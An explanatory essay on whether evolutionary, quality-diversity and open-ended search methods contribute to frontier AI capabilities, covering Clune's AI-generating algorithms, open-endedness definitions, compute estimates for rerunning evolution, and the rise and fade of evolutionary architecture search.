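# Do Evolutionary and Open-Ended Methods Matter for Frontier AI Capabilities?

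## What are evolutionary and open-ended methods, and how do they differ from ordinary AI training?

Evolutionary methods search for solutions by keeping a collection of candidates, making altered copies of them, scoring the copies and building the next round from those that scored well. A candidate can be almost anything a computer can store and test, such as a robot's shape, a program or a paragraph of instructions. Open-ended methods are meant to keep producing new and learnable things without a fixed end point. The two ideas are separate, but some systems combine them, and many of the researchers behind both wanted to reproduce in software what biological evolution did on Earth.

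The strongest AI models are trained mainly by gradient descent rather than evolutionary search. Researchers now also run evolutionary searches that use these models, and sometimes make such searches part of the models' training. How much these searches contribute, or could contribute, to the abilities of the most advanced models is disputed, and the answer depends on what each method does.

### How developers make a frontier model

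A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. To train one by gradient descent, developers run it on some data and measure its error. An algorithm called backpropagation then works backwards through the calculation to find which direction of change in each parameter would reduce the error. The training program moves each parameter a small step in that direction and repeats the process. When each step uses only a sample of the data, the method is called stochastic gradient descent.

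The leading companies publish little about how they apply this. Anthropic gives the order of training stages for Claude Opus 5 (pretraining, then post-training and fine-tuning) but few details. The DeepLearning.AI article *Behold Mythos!* lists the size, architecture, training data and methods of two other Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, as undisclosed. The details therefore have to come from open projects. One of the fullest accounts is *K2-Horizon* (2026), in which a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence documents six models, the largest with about 375 billion parameters.

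That model began with pretraining, the stage that used most of the computing power. It learned to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, over 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. A middle stage continued this training on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material. The team then used reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts. They made five specialist copies, for search, tool use and three other domains. Each copy acted in an environment such as a sandboxed computer, a checking program scored the outcome, and the update made successful behaviour more likely. The team merged the five sets of weights into one model and finished with training on demonstrations. Gradient descent produced all the changes to the weights, apart from the merging and some averaging.

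People made most of the choices around it. They set the size of the training steps using a rule fitted on models of several sizes, and chose the data mix based on predictions of how each mix would score at full scale. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues at NVIDIA describe one such choice in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026). They trained two versions of a model on 100 billion extra tokens each, one with records of AI agents at work in the mix and one without, and then fine-tuned both versions identically. The version trained with the records solved 63.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software problems, against 60.5% for the other, and the team kept the records in its training recipe.

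This is already a very short search, in which somebody varied the recipe, scored the results and kept the better version. Researchers distinguish an inner loop, which trains one model, from an outer loop, which searches over ways of building, training or using models. In the two projects above, people ran the outer loop by hand. An algorithm can run it instead, and it need not be an evolutionary one. Clune (2019) points out in *AI-GAs* that policy gradients, a standard reinforcement learning technique, can also drive an outer loop. Each trial in the outer loop may require a whole training run in the inner one, which is why the K2 team settled its main pretraining decisions through small experiments.

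### The evolutionary loop

*The Basics* (Miikkulainen, 2026) outlines the basic evolutionary loop on a lecture slide. The algorithm starts with a population of random solutions and scores each with a fitness function. It selects the best as parents and creates offspring by mutation (a change to one parent) and recombination (a mixture of several). It then scores the offspring and repeats the process.

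Suppose the candidates are instructions for a language model that has to solve 20 arithmetic word problems, and fitness is the number the model solves correctly. The model never changes. In each generation, the search keeps the two best instructions and makes two new ones from them. The scores here are invented.

| Generation | Candidate | Instruction | Correct out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Give only the answer. | 9 |
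| 1 | B | Reason step by step, then answer. | 13 |
| 1 | C | Restate the question, then answer. | 10 |
| 1 | D | Write a program that computes the answer. | 4 |
| 2 | E, a mutation of B | Reason step by step, check the arithmetic, then answer. | 15 |
| 2 | F, a recombination of B and C | Restate the question, reason step by step, then answer. | 14 |

B and C survive the first generation and compete with their offspring in the second. E and F win, so a third generation would start from them. The best score has risen from 13 to 15 without anyone needing to know why checking the arithmetic helps.

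The evolutionary loop needs only a score for each candidate. Backpropagation needs an error that changes smoothly with the parameters so that it can compute a direction of improvement, and there is no such direction from the instruction "give only the answer" to "reason step by step". Optimising with only a score is called black-box optimisation, and Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, count evolutionary algorithms among the most successful methods for it. But a score provides much less information than backpropagation does, because it is one number however large the candidate, whereas a single backward pass gives a direction for each of several hundred billion parameters. Reinforcement learning is somewhere between the two. Its reward can be as crude as whether a test passes, but backpropagation still computes how to change the weights to make the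 rewarded actions more likely.

### Why keep candidates that are not the best?

In this imagined case, candidate D scored 4 because the model usually wrote the program without running it. A slightly different version of D, "write a program that computes the answer, run it and report the output", might have scored 19. The search will probably never try that version, because it discarded D in the first generation and now works on variants of E and F.

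Evolutionary researchers call this premature convergence. The textbook chapter *Searching for / utilizing diversity* explains that once all the candidates resemble one another, recombining them produces nothing new, and the search becomes close to random. The problem is worst when the fitness function is deceptive, meaning that the search must pass through low-scoring candidates to reach a high-scoring one. One remedy is to keep an archive of past candidates, including some that are not the best, and create new candidates from it. A mediocre candidate that later leads to a good one is called a stepping stone. *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot learning to walk forward. Settings that make it turn right are useless for this, but they may be a good starting point for finding settings that work.

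The best-known illustration comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by picking the ones they liked and letting the software mutate and cross them. According to *Interactive Neuroevolution*, another chapter of the same textbook, visitors could branch off from any image that someone else had published. One lineage ended in a convincing skull. Its ancestors looked like a crescent moon, a comet, a drop of water and a mask, and nobody had picked them with a skull in mind. When researchers later tried to evolve the same skull, using similarity to it as the fitness, the runs reproduced the rough outline but missed most of the details. Watching how people used the site led Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman to novelty search, which drops the performance score and rewards candidates only for behaving differently from earlier ones.

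Pure novelty can produce a great deal that is merely odd. Quality-diversity methods therefore look for many different kinds of solution and for the best of each kind. The standard example is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in their 2015 paper. The user chooses a fitness measure and a few features in which solutions may differ, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides the range of each feature into intervals. The result is a grid of cells. The algorithm places some random candidates in the cells that match their features and then repeats two steps:

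1. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a changed copy of the candidate in it.
2. Measure the copy's fitness and features. If the cell that matches its features is empty, or holds a candidate with a lower fitness, the copy takes the cell.

Candidates compete only with others that share their features. If one feature in the arithmetic example had been "asks for a program", D would have kept its cell with a score of 4 because it had no rival there, and its improved offspring could have appeared.

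Mouret and Clune tested the algorithm on small neural networks that had to judge whether both halves of an eight-pixel image contained a certain kind of pattern. Over 20 runs per method, with equal numbers of evaluations, MAP-Elites filled more of the grid than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm. It also found a better single best network, even though the ordinary algorithm was designed only to find the best one. The researchers traced the ancestry of four of the winning networks and found that the lineages had passed through many regions of the grid. The paper was a preliminary draft. Mouret and Clune planned to redo the experiments and suspected that the result was due in large part to the task being deceptive.

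Keeping an archive can also slow the search. Trials used on the offspring of mediocre candidates leave fewer for the offspring of the best one, which is a waste when steady improvement leads straight to the goal. *Searching for / utilizing diversity* reports maze experiments in which quality-diversity methods did worse than plain optimisation when the chosen features had little to do with reaching the goal. But archives have also helped beyond toy networks. In Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, coding agents rewrite their own code around a fixed language model. The system performed worse without its archive, and the best agent's ancestors included some that scored lower than their own parents.

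### What makes a process open-ended?

For a long time, "open-ended" was an informal term for the impression that evolution never stops producing new things. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), by Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind, defines a system as open-ended, from an observer's point of view, if the sequence of things it produces is both novel and learnable.

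The formal version imagines an observer who watches the system's products arrive and tries to predict later ones. Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the observer's error in predicting the product at time $T$ after seeing everything up to time $t$. The system is novel if, for every $t$ and every later $T$, there is a still later $T'$ with

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

In words, for an observer who stopped learning at $t$, something harder to predict always lies further ahead. The system is learnable if, whenever $t < t' < T$,

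$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)],$$

so that having seen more of the past always helps.

A television showing random static is not open-ended, because the viewer soon learns the statistics of the static, and after that nothing on the screen is new in the relevant sense. A television that keeps switching to arbitrary, unrelated channels is not open-ended either, because the channels already seen don't help the viewer predict the next one. Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a machine that designs aircraft. A mouse would find the designs novel but incomprehensible, while a superintelligent alien would understand them but find nothing new. Only an engineering student, whose knowledge lies between theirs, would find the designs open-ended.

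Taken literally, the definition requires endless novelty, which no experiment can confirm, so the paper also allows for systems that are open-ended over a limited period. Its example is AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained on a vast range of simulated tasks. The novelty of AdA's abilities began to level off after about a month of training.

The definition does not require mutation or selection. Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley's earlier set of conditions applied only to evolutionary processes, a restriction that Hughes and colleagues deliberately dropped. The search for arithmetic instructions is evolutionary but not open-ended, because its score cannot rise above 20 and its task never changes. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, is open-ended but not evolutionary. It improved through reinforcement learning against itself, without mutation or recombination, and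 its successive versions kept playing in ways that surprised experts and that experts could learn from. POET, which evolves simulated terrains together with the agents that cross them, is both evolutionary and open-ended, though it stops being open-ended when it runs out of kinds of terrain.

The same paper argues that a language model trained only to predict a fixed body of text is neither, because an observer who has modelled that text has nothing more to discover. The answer is less clear for a model also trained with reinforcement learning, because its attempts are new data. But where people choose the domains and write the programs that check the attempts, as in *K2-Horizon*, those choices probably limit the model's novelty much as the rules of Go limit AlphaGo's.

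### Where such methods can enter, and what would make them matter

Evolutionary or open-ended methods can take over from gradient descent or a human designer in four parts of AI development. These parts differ mostly in the resources one trial requires.

One thing an evolutionary search can change is a model's weights. Evolution strategies, for example, add random noise to the weights and then move them in the direction of the noise that scored well, without any backpropagation. This makes them a direct alternative to gradient descent, which also adjusts the weights.

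Outer-loop search can also be used to design architectures and learning rules. This use takes the most compute, because testing a new design fairly requires training a network with it, at least for a while. The alternative is to rely on human researchers, who have good intuitions and run small experiments.

Training tasks are a third thing these methods can evolve. Each candidate is a problem or a simulated world, and its fitness has to reflect how much a learner gains from it, which is hard to measure. Clune proposed AI-generating algorithms that would learn architectures, learning rules and environments together, and he judged generating the environments to be the least studied part and probably the hardest.

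The last place is outside the model, in the prompts, programs and agents that people build around it while its weights stay fixed. Trials here take little compute, often no more than running the model on some test problems. The model can also generate the variations. Hughes and colleagues note that language models have absorbed enough human knowledge to make meaningful changes to a text or a program, whereas older methods altered symbols at random. Mouret's page *Quality Diversity Algorithms* lists two prominent uses of MAP-Elites in this area: AlphaEvolve, Google's system for evolving programs, and a search for prompts that would make Meta's Llama 3 misbehave. This kind of search is not fully separate from training, because developers can train the next model on whatever it finds.

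A method is a main route to frontier capability if the frontier would fall well behind without it, and marginal if ordinary methods would soon fill the gap. Finding evolutionary search in any of these places therefore doesn't show how much it matters. A company might run an evolutionary search every day and lose almost nothing by switching it off, if its engineers, or the same model sampled many times, would have found equally good programs for similar money. A search that ran once could matter a great deal if it found an architecture that nobody would otherwise have found for years. The most useful evidence is a comparison with ordinary methods on the same budget, together with some idea of how long those methods would take to catch up. Outsiders can mostly only estimate that delay for the leading closed models, because their makers disclose so little about training.

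## Why might algorithms that generate AI beat hand-designed training?

Clune made the fullest argument for automating the outer loop in 2019, when he compared two routes to general AI, meaning AI roughly as smart as people or smarter. On the route he called the manual path, researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and must then fit them together into a working machine. Clune thought most of the field was on this path without saying so, because most papers introduce or refine a single component.

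Clune listed nearly 60 candidate building blocks, from convolution and attention to causal reasoning and theory of mind, and called the list very partial. Combining them seemed no easier than finding them, because a component that works well with some components may fail with others. The most ambitious combinations he knew of had between six and thirteen parts. A machine with hundreds of parts might need a team on the scale of the Apollo programme, but the research culture rewards small groups for publishing a few papers a year.

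An AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, would instead learn the blocks and their arrangement. Clune thought this could win partly because of the history of machine learning. In computer vision, researchers first programmed systems by hand. They then designed features such as edge detectors and let a learning algorithm decide how to use them. From about 2012 they trained whole networks on raw images, and these worked better and adapted more easily to new tasks. Speech recognition and translation changed in the same way, and by 2019 automatic search was finding architectures that beat hand-designed ones on well-known image benchmarks. Clune expected learned parts to keep replacing hand-designed ones, eventually including the machinery of machine learning.

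His other reason was that Darwinian evolution, a very simple algorithm, produced the human mind starting from the first replicators. In his view, an algorithm that generates general intelligence is therefore the only approach that we know can work.

### What an AI-GA would have to learn

Clune divided the work into three "pillars". The first, searching for architectures, was already the most studied. The second was learning the learning algorithm itself, which researchers call meta-learning. It had two main forms. One finds starting weights from which ordinary gradient descent can quickly learn any task in a given family. The other trains a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, on many tasks, each of which requires learning something new. The network's weights stay fixed during a task, so it has to store what it learns in its changing internal activity. The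 outer loop, which adjusts the weights between tasks, therefore produces a learning algorithm that runs inside the network.

The third pillar is generating the environments. Programs that learn Go by playing themselves face ever stronger opponents, but they will never learn to write poetry this way because the game stays the same. An AI-GA would also have to invent new worlds, and Clune did not know how to score them. The obvious measure, the intelligence of the agents a world produces, gives no guidance at the start. Borrowing an illustration from Stanley and Lehman, he compared this to trying to breed human-level intelligence from bacteria by selecting those that do best on IQ tests.

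Clune tentatively suggested rewarding an environment if agents from earlier environments learn it faster than beginners do, and if it is neither too easy nor too hard for them to make progress. The first condition is meant to exclude worlds that are difficult in arbitrary ways. Clune and his colleagues had already built the terrain generator POET and were working on Generative Teaching Networks, which produce training data for another network. One of these generated images that people could not recognise, but a student network trained on them learned to read real handwritten digits four times faster than one trained on the real images.

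The team trained that teaching network by gradient descent, working backwards through the student's entire learning process. Clune accordingly objected to calling AI-GAs an "evolutionary approach". Evolution is only one option for the outer loop, and Bayesian optimisation (which uses a statistical model of past trials to choose the next one) is another. He also feared that the many machine learning researchers who had written off evolutionary methods would dismiss AI-GAs by association. The distinction also limits how much his argument supports evolutionary search, since an AI-GA could succeed with gradient descent in every loop.

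Clune thought the AI-GA path was more likely than the manual path to reach general AI first, though he was highly uncertain and believed either could. He also expected the manual path to produce better systems in the near and middle term, as hand-designed features had in vision before 2012. The success of hand-designed training since 2019 is therefore not enough to refute him.

### A few components went a long way

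But that success needed far fewer building blocks than his list suggested. Most current language models are versions of the transformer, an architecture that repeats a small set of parts many times. Its main ingredients (attention, skip connections, normalisation and a refined form of gradient descent) were all on the list. Capsules, Hebbian learning and many other entries have played little part. Nobody had to build separate modules for causal reasoning or theory of mind, because the models learned at least some of both from their training data.

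Even part of the second pillar came about this way. A language model that sees a few examples of a new task in its prompt can often do the task without any change to its weights. Meta-learning researchers had trained recurrent networks specifically to learn like that, but language models gained the ability as a by-product of training to predict text.

The argument for simply continuing on this course rests on scaling laws. When researchers train models of several sizes, they find that the error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve as they use more computing power. A common form of the curve is

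$$L(C) = L_\infty + aC^{-b},$$

where $L$ is the error, $C$ is the compute, $L_\infty$ is the error that no amount of training would remove, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the smaller models. If $b$ were 0.05, ten times the compute would remove about 11% of the removable error, and another tenfold increase would remove 11% of the rest. These returns diminish, but a company can estimate them before it pays for a large run. Clune could offer nothing similar for an AI-GA, and called the amount of compute it would need an open question.

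Companies have increased the compute used to train frontier language models fivefold each year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. *Trends in AI* describes AI progress as "dominated by scale".

Progress also came from better training methods. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in her 2020 forecast, was roughly right about investment but badly underestimated improvements in training methods. It uses figures from John Crox, who combined data for 2020 to 2025 with projections for the following years. In his figures, compute grows 3.6-fold each year and better methods make each unit of compute 3.0 times as effective, so better methods contribute nearly as much as bigger computers. Until recently, people found almost all of these improvements by running the outer loop by hand. The record since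 2019 therefore counts against the idea that general AI needs hundreds of separately invented parts, but it also shows how much work an automated outer loop could take over.

Clune also considered the possibility that a few parts would be enough. He wrote that the AI-GA approach is itself a search for a small set of simple building blocks, "so true unification would validate it". This makes his thesis suspiciously hard to disprove, because he can say the manual path is too hard if intelligence needs many blocks and count it as an AI-GA if only a few are needed.

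But the remark applies only if everything is being learned from a few basic principles. In frontier training, people still make most of the design choices, so today's models don't show that Clune was right. A narrower version of his thesis is that algorithms will overtake people at designing architectures, learning rules and environments before general AI arrives. That version would be wrong if general AI arrived while people were still making most of those choices.

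### Two readings of the Bitter Lesson

Both camps appeal to *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by Rich Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation had proved the most effective by a large margin. His explanation was that computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers tend to work as if the amount available to them were fixed, in which case building human knowledge into a system is one of the few ways to improve it. Soon afterwards much more computation becomes available, and general methods outperform the systems built this way. In notes on the essay, Michael Nielsen identifies these general methods as search and learning.

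Supporters of scaling take this as advice to keep the learning method simple and make it bigger. The roboticist Rodney Brooks published a critical reply, *A Better Lesson*, about a week later. It linked Sutton's essay to a fashion among newcomers for designing learning networks and giving them massive computing power. Clune instead cited Sutton to argue that an AI-GA should gain the most as computation gets cheaper, because it could use any amount of it.

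So far the scaling reading has the better evidence. Sutton's lesson favours methods that turn extra computation into better performance, and a method can use a great deal of computation without improving much. Pretraining has kept producing good gains across a 10,000-fold increase in computation. Clune conceded that the manual path is more compute-efficient and so has an advantage while compute is scarce. He also wrote that he would be much more confident in AI-GAs if vastly more compute became available. Vastly more did become available, and developers got their best results by using it to train hand-designed models. This is only modest evidence against him, because nobody is known to have tried a complete AI-GA at that scale.

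Clune's reading looks like the better guide to what comes next. The choices that people still make in frontier training build in human knowledge, an approach that Sutton expected to lose. Pretraining also depends on text that people have written, and cheaper chips do not produce more of it. If good text runs short, developers will have to use computation to generate useful training data, which is the purpose of the third pillar. Reinforcement learning in simulated environments already does some of this, although people still design many of the environments.

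### What would it cost to repeat evolution?

Evolution shows that an algorithm can generate intelligence, but it had a whole planet and hundreds of millions of years to do it. Cotra's 2020 forecast includes an attempt to count the computation involved, which Epoch AI summarises. She assumed that the average ancestor had about as much brainpower as a nematode, a tiny worm, and that about $10^{21}$ such creatures were alive at any time. If each nervous system performs about $10^4$ operations a second, and roughly $10^{16}$ seconds have passed since the first neurons, the total is

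$$10^{21} \times 10^{4} \times 10^{16} = 10^{41}\ \text{operations}.$$

Cotra gave only a 10% weight to the possibility that transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact like that of the Industrial Revolution, would need about this much computation. In a draft review, *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt instead calculated how much computation all the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun could support at the efficiency of a human body. Their upper bound was $2 \times 10^{40}$, a fifth of Cotra's estimate.

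Nobody is going to repeat evolution by brute force, which would take about $10^{41}$ operations. The largest training run in Epoch AI's published findings, for xAI's Grok 4, used about $5 \times 10^{26}$. Companies disclose little, and newer runs are probably larger, but even a run of $10^{28}$ would be ten trillion times too small. If training compute kept growing fivefold each year, it would take about 20 years to get from Grok 4 to $10^{41}$. Epoch AI also finds that training costs rise 3.5-fold each year, and at that rate the final run would cost more than 100 billion times as much as Grok 4's.

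Shulman and Bostrom had reached the same conclusion by counting neurons in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). They calculated that simulating a billion years of nervous systems within one year would take between $10^{31}$ and $10^{44}$ operations per second. The largest AI data centre known today can perform about $10^{21}$. Neither their estimate nor Cotra's includes the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment.

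The usual reply is that nobody needs to repeat all of evolution. Shulman and Bostrom listed ways in which evolution was wasteful as a search for intelligence. It selected mostly for other things, such as immune systems that could keep up with parasites, and it kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. An engineer could avoid much of this waste and could test agents in a simple artificial world. This might save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and Shulman and Bostrom saw no good way to tell which. Getting from $10^{41}$ to $10^{28}$ requires saving 13, so the savings might or might not be enough. They doubted that they would be. Clune was more hopeful, and suggested a further shortcut: giving the environment generator internet access so that it could build tasks from textbooks, videos and existing benchmarks.

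Training on human data has greatly reduced the compute needed to produce capable AI. On Cotra's figures, evolution performed about $10^{25}$ operations a second, so Grok 4's entire training run used about as many operations as 50 seconds of evolution. Yet Grok 4 can write computer programs, and no 50 seconds of evolution produced a comparable ability. Backpropagation explains part of the difference, and so does the training text, which records what billions of already evolved brains had worked out. Human data therefore makes the compute an AI-GA would need look much more attainable. But the more an AI-GA relies on that data, the weaker the argument from biology becomes, because evolution had no such data to learn from.

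### Could evolution simply have been lucky?

Shulman and Bostrom point out that we can't infer from our own existence whether evolution finds intelligence easily or needed extreme luck. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in $10^{1000}$ of the planets that have life, everyone who wondered about the question would live on a planet where it did. We know that evolution can produce intelligence, but not how much computation it would take to do so again. If Earth was lucky, a faithful rerun would almost always fail, and Cotra's $10^{41}$ operations would cover only one attempt.

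How much this matters depends on a dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, people should favour theories on which there are many observers like themselves. There would be vastly more such observers if they evolve easily, so people should believe that they do, almost regardless of other evidence. Some philosophers find this hard to accept. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from the observers who actually exist. All of those observers evolved somewhere, so the fact that we evolved is not evidence of how easily observers evolve, and we need other evidence to settle the question.

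Shulman and Bostrom point to octopuses, crows and elephants, which developed complex learning, memory and tool use separately from the human line. Humans and octopuses last shared an ancestor at least 560 million years ago, a wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Humans could have evolved even if octopuses had never become clever, so luck in our own ancestry does not explain octopus intelligence. These separate origins suggest that getting from simple nervous systems to fairly clever animals is not extraordinarily hard.

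The timing of human evolution also weakens the objection. Earth probably had about a billion habitable years left when humans appeared. If our evolution had required a long series of very improbable steps, even the planets that completed them would tend to do so near the end of their habitable period. In a model with seven such steps, only 21% of those planets finish as early as Earth did. None of this rules out a very improbable event before the shared ancestor, such as the origin of neurons, and Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the objection is weaker than it first appears but still has some force.

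They also separate two conclusions that people draw from evolution. One is that evolutionary algorithms could produce intelligence if run on fast enough computers. The other is that engineers will probably produce it too, by whatever method, because a problem that a blind process solved cannot be very hard. The second conclusion supports the manual path at least as much as it supports AI-GAs. Evolution may show that Clune's approach can work, but not that it would be faster than the manual path.

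### What language models changed

One problem for the 2019 version of the thesis was that POET could vary environments only in limited ways. It could change the width of a gap or the height of a tree stump, but as Clune noted, it could never produce a door, a game of chess or a mathematics problem. He wanted a way to describe any possible environment and proposed using neural networks. He also warned that these networks might be too expressive, leaving the algorithm to search an unmanageable space of mostly nonsense.

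A language model can help avoid this problem. It can write an environment as a computer program, which can describe almost anything. Hughes and colleagues credit such models with making meaningful changes, and these changes keep the search away from most nonsensical environments. For example, a model asked to vary a maze might add a locked door and hide the key.

Language models may also help score environments. Clune had left open how to keep an algorithm generating environments that people find interesting. Measuring how much an agent learns is not enough, because an agent can keep learning from a thousand slightly different obstacle courses. A language model can judge which learnable tasks are different enough to be worth adding, because it has learned from human writing what people tend to find interesting.

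Starting with a language model makes the thesis more practical but less radical. Clune imagined an algorithm that would bootstrap itself from almost nothing, whereas the revised version begins with the most expensive product of the manual path, although he did expect each path to speed up the other. A judge trained on human writing may also share human blind spots, and could reject stepping stones whose value nobody has noticed yet. And it becomes harder to tell what the search contributes, because much of its success in finding good environments may come from the model guiding it.

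## Why did evolutionary architecture search rise and then fade?

Of Clune's three pillars, architecture search had the best record in 2019, and evolution had found some of the networks that were beating hand-designed ones. But developers built the large language models of the following years on the transformer, which researchers had designed by hand in 2017. This part of the thesis has been tested unusually well, because researchers compared evolution with reinforcement learning, gradient descent and random search, sometimes on equal budgets.

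### The parts of an architecture search

A neural network's architecture is the set of operations it performs and how the results of each feed into others. *Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018) divides the search for an architecture into three parts. The search space is the set of architectures the search could reach. The search strategy determines which to try next. The performance estimate is a judgement of how good a candidate is, and it is most reliable when the candidate has been fully trained.

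People define the search space, and they can build much of the answer into it. The NASNet space, which several famous searches used, contains image classifiers made by stacking copies of two small modules called cells. The stacking is fixed, so the search only chooses what goes inside the cells. Each cell has five steps, and each step applies an operation to each of two earlier results and adds the outputs. The operations come from a short list of standard ones, so even a random choice usually gives a sensible network.

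### The rise

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, trained one network to design others. This "controller" generated the design of an image classifier one choice at a time, including the size and number of its filters. The system then trained that classifier and used its accuracy as the controller's reward. It trained 12,800 classifiers in all, 800 at a time on 800 GPUs. The best classifier mislabeled 3.65% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, compared with 3.46% for the best hand-designed network in the comparison. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) puts the running time at two weeks and traces the field's modern revival to this result.

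Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, replaced the controller with an evolutionary loop in the NASNet space:

1. Build 100 random architectures, train a small version of each and record its accuracy on images held back from training. These are the population.
2. Draw 25 members of the population at random and take the most accurate one as the parent.
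3. Copy the parent and make one random change, such as swapping an operation or taking an input from a different place.
4. Train the copy, record its accuracy and add it to the population.
5. Remove the oldest member, however accurate it is, and return to step 2.

The search stopped after 20,000 models. Earlier versions of this algorithm removed the worst candidate instead of the oldest. Because training is noisy, a mediocre architecture that got a lucky score could then stay in the population for the whole run and produce many offspring. Removing the oldest means every member soon disappears, so a design can last only through descendants that score well when trained from scratch. Real and colleagues offered this explanation as a conjecture and tested it on a toy problem in which noisy scores were the only difficulty, where removing the oldest also did better.

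Each experiment ran on 450 GPUs for about seven days, or about 3,150 GPU-days. The team ran five experiments each with evolution, reinforcement learning and random search. Evolution got halfway to its final accuracy in about half the time reinforcement learning needed. By the end, both were ahead of random search and about equally accurate, though the evolved networks took less computation to run.

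The best-known result, AmoebaNet-A, set a record of 83.9% on ImageNet, a benchmark of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. At about 87 million parameters, AmoebaNet-A scored 82.8%, compared with 82.7% for a network found by reinforcement learning and 81.5% for the best hand-designed network in the team's table. Enlarging it to 469 million parameters added 1.1 points, nearly as much as the 1.3 points the search had gained over hand design.

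*The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) then applied a similar search to language, using 200 of Google's TPU chips and scoring candidates on English-to-German translation. Training an ordinary transformer for this task took ten hours on one chip, so the search trained each candidate briefly and kept training only those that scored above the population's average. The winner combined attention with convolution, an operation that mixes neighbouring words. It scored a record 29.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, and a smaller version matched the original large transformer with 37.6% fewer parameters.

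This search started with copies of the transformer. When the team started from random architectures instead, the best models reached a perplexity of 5.23 rather than 4.50. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. Within that budget, evolution could improve on the transformer but came nowhere near inventing a comparable architecture from scratch.

### Random search came close

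One way to find out what selection contributes is to pick candidates at random instead. Early papers made only weak comparisons of this kind. One compared its method with a single random architecture, and another with 8 random architectures on one benchmark and 24 on the other.

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, gave random search a fairer test by combining it with weight sharing, a shortcut that other search methods already used. They trained one large network that contained all the candidate architectures, updating a randomly chosen candidate at each step, rather than training each one separately. They could then use the shared weights to score thousands of random candidates and fully train only the most promising ones. They also tested random search with early stopping, which trains candidates separately but drops weak ones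 before training finishes.

| Method | How it picks candidates | Search cost in GPU-days | Average error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmoebaNet-B | Evolution | 3,150 | 2.55% |
| NASNet-A | Reinforcement learning | 2,000 | 2.65% |
| DARTS, as rerun by Li and Talwalkar | Gradient descent | 10 | 2.78% |
| Random search with weight sharing | Chance | 9.7 | 2.85% |
| Random search with early stopping | Chance | 9 | 3.03% |

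Only the last three rows can be compared fairly, because they share a search space. DARTS, a leading method at the time, beat random search with weight sharing by 0.07 points. On Penn Treebank, a small language benchmark, random search with weight sharing reached a perplexity of 55.5, slightly better than the published DARTS result of 55.7. But when Li and Talwalkar repeated their random search with different random seeds, it reached only 56.5. The two runs differed by 1.0, more than the 0.2 difference between the methods. Li and Talwalkar also could not exactly reproduce any of the 12 recent conference papers that they checked.

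Yang, Esperança and Carlucci also compared eight search methods on five image datasets in 2020 and found that many barely beat the average random architecture from the same search space. Training tricks made more difference than the choice of architecture. In translation, *Scalable Transformers for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) reports BLEU scores of 29.2 for a well-trained ordinary transformer and 29.7 for the best of a set of randomly chosen parts of a larger one. These scores make the Evolved Transformer's 29.8 look less impressive, although the training methods differed.

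Evolution still beat random search in the controlled experiments with AmoebaNet. *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (Bender, Liu and colleagues, 2020) tried progressively larger and harder search spaces and found realistic tasks on which efficient search substantially outperformed random search. Random search most likely did well in early work because most architectures in those search spaces were already good. *Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) describes many of the early spaces as so heavily biased that random search performs well. Random search does poorly in Primer's own space, which consists of programs built from basic mathematical operations. In that space, 78% of random programs as long as the transformer's could not train for more than five minutes before becoming numerically unstable.

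### Why did the field move on?

Evolutionary search faded partly because gradient descent could also search for architectures. DARTS puts all the options for each part of the network into a weighted mixture, trains the mixture, and keeps the options with the largest weights. *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) applied this approach to transformers. Each search cost about $1,250, compared with up to $150,000 for the Evolved Transformer, and the results were slightly better in three of four runs.

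That explains why evolution lost to other kinds of search, but not why architecture search as a whole mattered so little to large language models. Cost is a weak explanation, since $150,000 is small compared with the price of a frontier training run and developers can reuse the architecture that a search finds. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) points out that Google used the Evolved Transformer for its chatbot Meena without a new search.

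A better explanation is that architecture search had less to find. In a 2020 study of scaling laws, OpenAI researchers compared transformers of equal size but different proportions. A wide model with 6 layers came within 3% of the error of a narrower one with 48, so searching over proportions could gain little. A different kind of layer might still do much better, and *Primer* suggests that some changes did.

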